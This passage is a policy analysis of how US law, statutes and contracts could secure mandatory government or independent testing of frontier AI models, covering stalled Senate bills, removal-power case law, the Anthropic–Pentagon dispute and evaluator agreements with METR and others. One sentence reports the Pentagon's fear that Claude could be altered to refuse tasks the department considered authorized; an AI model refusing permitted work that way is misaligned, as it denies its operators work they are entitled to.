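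Cruz objected. He thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), so the objection is weak evidence of how many senators would vote for the bill. Hawley endorsed mandatory testing in a newspaper article that day, but most bills need 60 votes, and there is no sign that Warner had them.

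### After the November elections

Any bill not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse when the new Congress begins, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created an AI review office in the Commerce Department, lapsed this way. Lawmakers had still not formally introduced the Great American AI Act in December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

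Democrats will take control of Congress in January, so Cruz will presumably lose his chairmanship. In October the committee's top Democrat offered her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Cruz had made overriding stronger state laws his condition for a deal, but Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three newest bills would do so. That makes the bills easier for Democrats to support and harder for Republicans.

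Trump can also veto a bill. His officials already want to see models before release, so he might accept a law that gives their practice a firmer legal basis. He is less likely to accept one that lets judges or independent experts overrule him.

### What a statute protects from a new president

A new president cannot abolish a body that Congress created, or move its main task elsewhere, without Congress's approval. If the law had listed broader risks, the commerce secretary could not have narrowed the center's research to national security. Companies would also still have to hand over models, whoever was in office.

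A statute could make the quickest difference by requiring publication. The center stopped publishing in 2026, and no law prevented it from doing so. Congress could require a public summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release, with sensitive details in a classified annex. If the law allowed it, outside groups could sue officials who ignored the deadline. Warner's July bill does not require such summaries, so testing under it could remain entirely secret.

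A law gives a testing body much less protection against a president who wants it to fail. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, had about as much protection as Congress can give, including its own statute, a director with a five-year term, and money from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the director with 20 months of the term left. An acting director then told staff to stop most work and declined to request the bureau's next funding. Lawsuits prevented the bureau's closure but could not make its leaders willing to enforce the law.

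A testing center would be even easier to neglect. Congress would normally have to vote on its budget every year, and its value depends on a few dozen specialists who could earn far more elsewhere. No court can order an administration to recruit good scientists or ask difficult questions. A president can also leave an acting official in the top job for months, as is the case at the center now.

### Whether Congress can protect the director

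A president can dismiss an official before a fixed term ends unless the law limits the reasons for dismissal, and the Supreme Court has made it much harder for Congress to write such limits.

In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress bar the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission except for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. The Court rejected similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in *Seila Law* (2020) and for the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). In both later cases, it reasoned that the president is responsible for executive power and must be able to control the people who use it.

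The Court then turned to boards with several members. In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, it let Trump keep two officials he had dismissed, one of them from the National Labor Relations Board, out of office while their cases continued. It said the Federal Reserve was different because it is a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". That September it let Trump remove Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission for the time being. In December it heard argument on whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, and most of the justices appeared to favor the president.

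Anyone drafting a law on AI testing should assume that a president can dismiss the head of an agency that has the power to block products, and probably the members of a board as well. Dismissals can also leave a board with too few members to act. Trump's dismissals did this to the National Labor Relations Board, which could not decide cases for most of 2025.

Congress may have more freedom to protect a lower-ranking official from dismissal. The Court has long allowed it to limit the dismissal of some "inferior officers", whom a department head can appoint. In *Seila Law*, the Court described this exception as covering officials with limited duties and no power to make policy. A chief tester who only runs evaluations and publishes the results fits that description better than one who can ban a model. Congress could give the tester some protection and leave the decision to block a model with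 the commerce secretary, who could still ignore a bad result but would have trouble hiding it.

Warner's July bill does not use this option. Board members would serve for up to three years, with no minimum term. The commerce secretary could also exclude a new member by deciding that member should not see classified information, and the bill lists no grounds for that decision.

### Objections and replies

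Critics most often complain that government review would delay new models. Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and foreign competitors would not have to wait unless they wanted to sell in the United States. Supporters can answer that the review can run alongside the company's own final checks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic already share models voluntarily without falling behind. This answer is convincing for a review of two or three weeks by a well-staffed center, but less convincing for a 45-day review by the center as it is now.

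The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and criminals and foreign governments used them in attacks around the world. Warner's July bill would give the same agency the weights of every American frontier model. Testing on the companies' computers would avoid most of this danger, although some classified tests might be hard to run there.

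Critics also fear that a president with the power to block releases would use it against companies that displease him. The fear is reasonable, since Trump's administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic months before it restricted the company's models. Supporters reply that the government has already used export rules to stop a model, with no published standard and no hearing. A law with written criteria and quick access to a judge would limit the power to block releases, but only if Congress also stopped officials from using export rules to get around the law, which none of the bills appears to do.

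The timing in the SAFE AI Act makes this worse. According to Hashim and colleagues, the commerce secretary could halt models almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Officials could therefore stop a model long before they had standards for using that power. If Trump signed the act in July 2027, the remaining provisions would start in January 2029, when a new president takes office and could decide how seriously to take them.

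Finally, large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and may welcome rules that keep rivals out. In response, the sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act varied its duties by company size. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Varying duties by size protects small companies but can leave gaps, because a startup with billions in investment and no sales might build a dangerous model. Warner's July bill does not exempt companies based on size. Publicly funded government testing would reduce costs for smaller developers, who would otherwise have to pay private auditors.

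Supporters of mandatory testing think these drawbacks are smaller than those of relying on promises. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's September bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves at the expense of their share price. Twenty organizations argued in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow", and called for government standards and mandatory, independent evaluations.

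## Contracts as a way to secure testing access

Officials could make model testing binding without waiting for Congress by writing it into a contract. The Commerce Department's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are only memoranda of understanding. To turn one into a contract, both sides would have to promise something definite and give something of value. The signing official would also need legal authority to commit the government, because American courts do not hold the government to promises made by officials without that authority.

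### Three forms of contract

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is the closest fit to the testing center's current work. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, each federal agency can let its laboratory directors sign CRADAs. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and services, but it cannot pay the company. NIST already uses CRADAs for its AI research consortium. An agency head can reserve 30 days to reject a CRADA or demand changes, so the commerce secretary could stop one before it began.

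The statute forbids a laboratory from disclosing a company's trade secrets. It also lets the laboratory withhold some results of the joint work, generally for up to five years (PolicyRisk). Companies would welcome this protection, but officials could use it to keep test results private long after a model's release. Courts enforce CRADAs. In 2008 the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most contract claims against the government, found that the Air Force had broken one by disclosing a company's confidential information.

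An "other transaction" is an agreement outside the usual rules on government purchasing and grants. Congress first allowed NASA to use them in 1958 and later extended the power to several other agencies. The parties set their own terms for disputes, intellectual property and termination. The Commerce Department can use them for its semiconductor programs but has no general authority, so the Defense or Energy Department might have to sign this kind of testing agreement. Defense officials would need to tie the testing to research or to a prototype that the military might use.

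Officials could also make testing a condition of buying AI. In a similar arrangement, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it for military use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests. But they take place when the military wants to use a model, which may be after its public release, and they stop if the military stops buying.

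A government department can quickly add a clause to many contracts. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Another secretary could require a testing clause the same way, and a successor could drop it from new contracts with another memo.

| Form | Who can sign for the government | What either side can enforce | How each side leaves |
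|---|---|---|---|
| CRADA | A laboratory director, with the agency's permission | Definite promises about access, work and confidentiality | As written; standard forms commonly let either side leave on 30 days' notice |
| Other transaction | An authorized official at an agency to which Congress has given the power | Whatever the parties agree, including their own procedure for disputes | As written; the government usually keeps a right to end it early |
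| Testing clause in a purchasing contract | A contracting officer | The government can withhold payment, claim damages or end the contract for breach; the company can claim what it is owed | The government can end it for its own convenience; the company must usually finish the current term |

A purchasing contract would give the government the most leverage over companies that want its business, but none over companies that do not sell to it. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) could cover both kinds of company, but they would need a reason to sign. Free security testing and classified intelligence about threats, which companies already value, might be enough to persuade them.

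### What a durable agreement would include

An agreement's terms affect its durability more than its legal form does. For example, a CRADA that either side can leave with 30 days' notice is barely more durable than a memorandum. The table gives a sample clause in plain words and the problem each part addresses.

| Term | Sample wording | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed duration | This agreement lasts four years. | A memorandum with no end date can also end at any time |
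| Notice | Either side may leave after 180 days' written notice, which both will publish. Models already in training stay covered. | A company or an administration could withdraw quietly just before an important release |
| Access by model and date | The company will provide every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with and without safeguards, at least 30 days before anyone outside the company can use it. | Vague wording lets a company decide that a model is not important enough |
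| Right to publish | The government may publish a summary 60 days after release. The company has 14 days to identify trade secrets, which the government will remove. | A company could block a critical report |
| Successor bodies | If the testing center closes, moves or stops testing, its rights pass to the federal body that takes over the work or, if none does within 60 days, to a private evaluator named in this agreement. | Officials have renamed the center twice and could dissolve it |
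| Remedy | A company that withholds a model will pay $5 million, and a court may order it to provide access. | The government would have trouble proving what a missed test had cost it |

The fixed sum helps because a court normally awards the money that a breach cost the other side, and it is hard to put a figure on what the public lost because scientists did not test a model. The parties can agree on the sum in advance, but a court may refuse to enforce it if it looks like a punishment instead of a reasonable estimate of the harm.

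### Testing the clause against a new president

Suppose a company signs this agreement in July 2028, and a president who dislikes it takes office on January 20, 2029. Dismissing the center's director, renaming the center, or moving it to another department would not affect the company's duty, because the contract is with the United States.

The president could have officials give notice on the first day. The agreement would then run until July 19, 2029. A company that releases a covered model every two months would have to provide about three more models, plus any others already in training. Congress and the public would have half a year's warning, whereas a memorandum would have ended immediately, possibly without anyone outside knowing.

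A president who leaves the agreement in place but ignores it is harder to draft against. The company would still have to offer its models, but the government could leave them untested. Under the successor term, the models would eventually go to the private evaluator, if that evaluator had also signed and had the money to do the work. The right to publish would help even less, since the clause uses "may" and officials could choose not to publish, as they have since June 2026. A drafter could fix this by making publication a duty, or by letting the private evaluator publish if the government does not.

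The clause also fails if both sides want to end the testing. They can cancel the contract by agreement, and members of the public usually cannot sue to save it. A contract would therefore work best when only one side has changed its mind. If a new administration opposed testing and the company found it a nuisance, the agreement could end within a day, but a statute would still require the testing.

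### Legal limits on binding the next government

Most government purchasing contracts include a termination for convenience clause, which lets the government cancel because it no longer wants what it ordered. Few private customers have this right. The government pays for the work done and the reasonable cost of stopping, but not for the profit the company expected on the rest. If it cancels a $10 million software contract halfway through, it might owe a little over $5 million. Since a 1963 ruling, courts have read this right into many contracts that omitted it. A company can challenge a cancellation made in bad faith, but such challenges rarely succeed.

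A 180-day notice period in a purchasing contract would bind the company but might not bind the government. CRADAs and other transaction agreements fall outside most purchasing rules, so their drafters have more freedom to omit the government's right to end the agreement without that notice.

The sovereign acts doctrine protects the government from liability when a general public measure prevents it from keeping a contract. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the Army had sold silk to a buyer and promised to ship it promptly. The federal Railroad Administration then barred silk from freight trains, and the price fell before the silk arrived. The Supreme Court refused to award damages because the government as a contractor was not liable for what it did as a sovereign. If a president banned the transfer of all unreleased models for security reasons, the government could use the same defense.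 The defense would be weaker if the ban affected only one company or was aimed at the contract itself.

*United States v. Winstar* (1996) shows that a change of law does not always excuse the government from a contract. During a banking crisis in the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. In return, the buyers could count an accounting item called supervisory goodwill toward the capital they had to hold. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, which left many of the banks with too little capital. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government was liable to three of them for breach of contract.

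The justices in the majority disagreed about the reasons. The lead opinion treated the promise roughly like insurance, under which Congress could still change the law but the government would bear the cost if it did. One of the three banks, Glendale Federal, won about $381 million, 15 years after the law changed.

Winstar would help an AI company less than it helped the banks. The case led to payments but did not restore the old rules, and a court would be very unlikely to order the government to resume testing. The banks had also lost a great deal of money, while a company whose models the government stopped testing would lose little and might save some staff time. The company would have a larger claim if it had spent money because of the agreement, for example on a secure room for classified tests.

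Testing under these contracts also depends on future funding. Federal law forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided, so agreements that last several years usually make later payments conditional on new funding. Congress could end the testing by giving the center no budget, even though companies would still have to provide their models under the contracts.

### California's agreement with truck makers

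California has already tried to write a contract that would survive a change of federal policy. In July 2023 its air quality regulator, the California Air Resources Board, signed the Clean Truck Partnership with the largest American truck makers. The companies promised to follow the state's rules on selling zero-emission trucks even if someone successfully challenged California's power to make them. The regulator agreed to relax some near-term pollution rules and give the companies more time to prepare for new ones.

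California needs federal waivers to set its own vehicle standards, and in June 2025 Trump signed resolutions from Congress that revoked several of them. On August 7 the Justice Department called the partnership illegal and told Daimler, Volvo and International to stop complying with it, Transport Topics reported. Those three companies and Paccar sued California four days later. They argued, among other things, that the agreement was an "underground regulation" that the state had adopted without the required procedure, according to JURIST's *Truck manufacturers sue California, ‘caught in crossfire’ of emissions battle*.

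The Federal Trade Commission had also opened an antitrust investigation into the partnership, which it closed once the four companies promised to abandon the deal and avoid similar ones with state regulators. Asianet Newsable reported that the commission objected partly because the agreement kept restrictions in place even if courts overturned the state's rules, and because it limited political accountability. California had wanted the restrictions to survive such rulings. The commission's objection has some merit, since voters who elect a new government usually expect it to be able to change policy.

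California then sued the companies for breach of contract. This gave the companies an argument for a court order against the state, because California could no longer claim that the threat of enforcement was only hypothetical. On October 31, 2025, Judge Dena Coggins, a Biden appointee, temporarily barred California from enforcing the partnership. She cited the state's lawsuit in her decision, according to *Federal judge blocks Calif. from enforcing zero-emission truck sales deal* (Nieves, 2025). The regulator said in a statement in FreightWaves' *Judge blocks CARB’s Clean Truck Partnership enforcement* that she rejected most of the companies' other requests and left the state's vehicle certification program alone.

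The injunction was preliminary, and the court did not decide whether the agreement was valid. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the companies and the federal government filed amended complaints in February 2026. In March, California asked the court to dismiss both complaints, and the companies opposed the request. In September, California won an injunction in a separate dispute over its federal waivers, according to the California Attorney General's Office (2026). That ruling did not restore the truck agreement, but a final victory for California in the waiver dispute could weaken the companies' argument that federal law overrides the agreement.

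An AI testing contract with the Commerce Department would avoid the main legal problem, because the federal government would be a party to it. A contract between California and an AI company would not avoid it, because if Congress preempted state laws on frontier models, the company could argue that the contract was effectively a state regulation. Federal officials might also tell the company to stop complying, as they told the truck makers, and few companies would choose to fight the federal government to keep a promise that costs them money.

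### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the federal government was the customer and wanted new terms. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year other transaction agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used its models.

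In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept two. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the dispute as part of broader tensions between the Pentagon and AI developers over intellectual property and the permitted uses of AI.

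On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also prohibited military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

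Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, pointed out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Anthropic had offered to help it switch suppliers. Instead, officials used two laws meant to keep saboteurs out of government systems. Anthropic had to challenge each action in a separate court, and the results so far conflict.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
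|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one designation |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation during the case |
| August 27 | Federal district court, California | Ruled that the measures it had blocked were unlawful |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |
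| October 13 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after Hegseth had announced the designation. Two days later, the same official emailed Anthropic about a new contract, writing that the two sides were "very close". Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

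The majority in Washington was much more deferential. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

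Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360. The company's request for a rehearing was still pending on November 20. Full appeals courts grant very few such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the same court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

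The contract did little to protect Anthropic. The company sued under the Constitution and federal statutes, not for breach of contract, and Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully. The contract was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company deciding whether to hold officials to a testing contract would have to consider how they might respond outside the contract.

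Anthropic's testing agreement was only a memorandum, but it was still in place in May, two months after several Commerce Department offices removed the company's products from their systems. Officials wanted to know what Anthropic's models could do, particularly after the company briefed them on Mythos that spring, and Anthropic wanted to keep working with the government. At least in this case, mutual interest protected the agreement more than its legal form did.

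### Contracts with private evaluators

A company can also give access to an independent group, which removes most of the dependence on government. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

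OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and can request a delay but not impose one. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may still find it hard to refuse such a request.

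METR has criticized a company that gives it access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* used some non-public material to assess that section of Anthropic's February 2026 report. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding that the risk from AI that automates research was very low. METR published both the original review and an updated version, with an appendix explaining the differences.

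Redaction can still take away much of a report's value. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers had to take METR's conclusion largely on trust. A contract could help by letting an independent person read the full text and overrule unnecessary redactions.

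Arrangements with private evaluators avoid the legal limits on government contracts. A private evaluator has no right to cancel for convenience unless the contract includes one, cannot use the sovereign acts defense, and does not need money from Congress. A new president cannot rename the evaluator or replace its director. On September 22, 2026, while the US testing center was publishing nothing, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched that day.

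The government can still interfere with private evaluators' work, however. The export order of June 2026, for example, would have cut off an evaluator's foreign staff from Anthropic's two newest models. A company that depends on federal contracts might also end a testing arrangement that annoyed the White House.

Private groups also generally lack the classified knowledge and access to National Security Agency specialists that help make government testing useful. They may be easier to attack as well. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year, though the key only gave access to models that were already public.

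The greatest weakness of testing under contract is that the company chooses the testers. It decides whom to invite, how much they see and whether to renew their contracts, and a company that wants no outside scrutiny can invite no one. Demand for outside evaluators should grow, because Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits from 2028 and the White House accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors. But an auditor may check whether a company follows its own rules without ever testing a model.

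A government contract that names a private evaluator as a backup, as in the sample clause, would reduce some of the weaknesses of both government and private testing. Government scientists would do the classified tests as long as the administration supported them. If it stopped, the evaluator would take over the unclassified tests. The evaluator would need to sign the contract itself so that it could sue if the government and the company decided to drop the testing. It would also need its own funding, because an administration that had stopped testing would be unlikely to pay someone else to continue.
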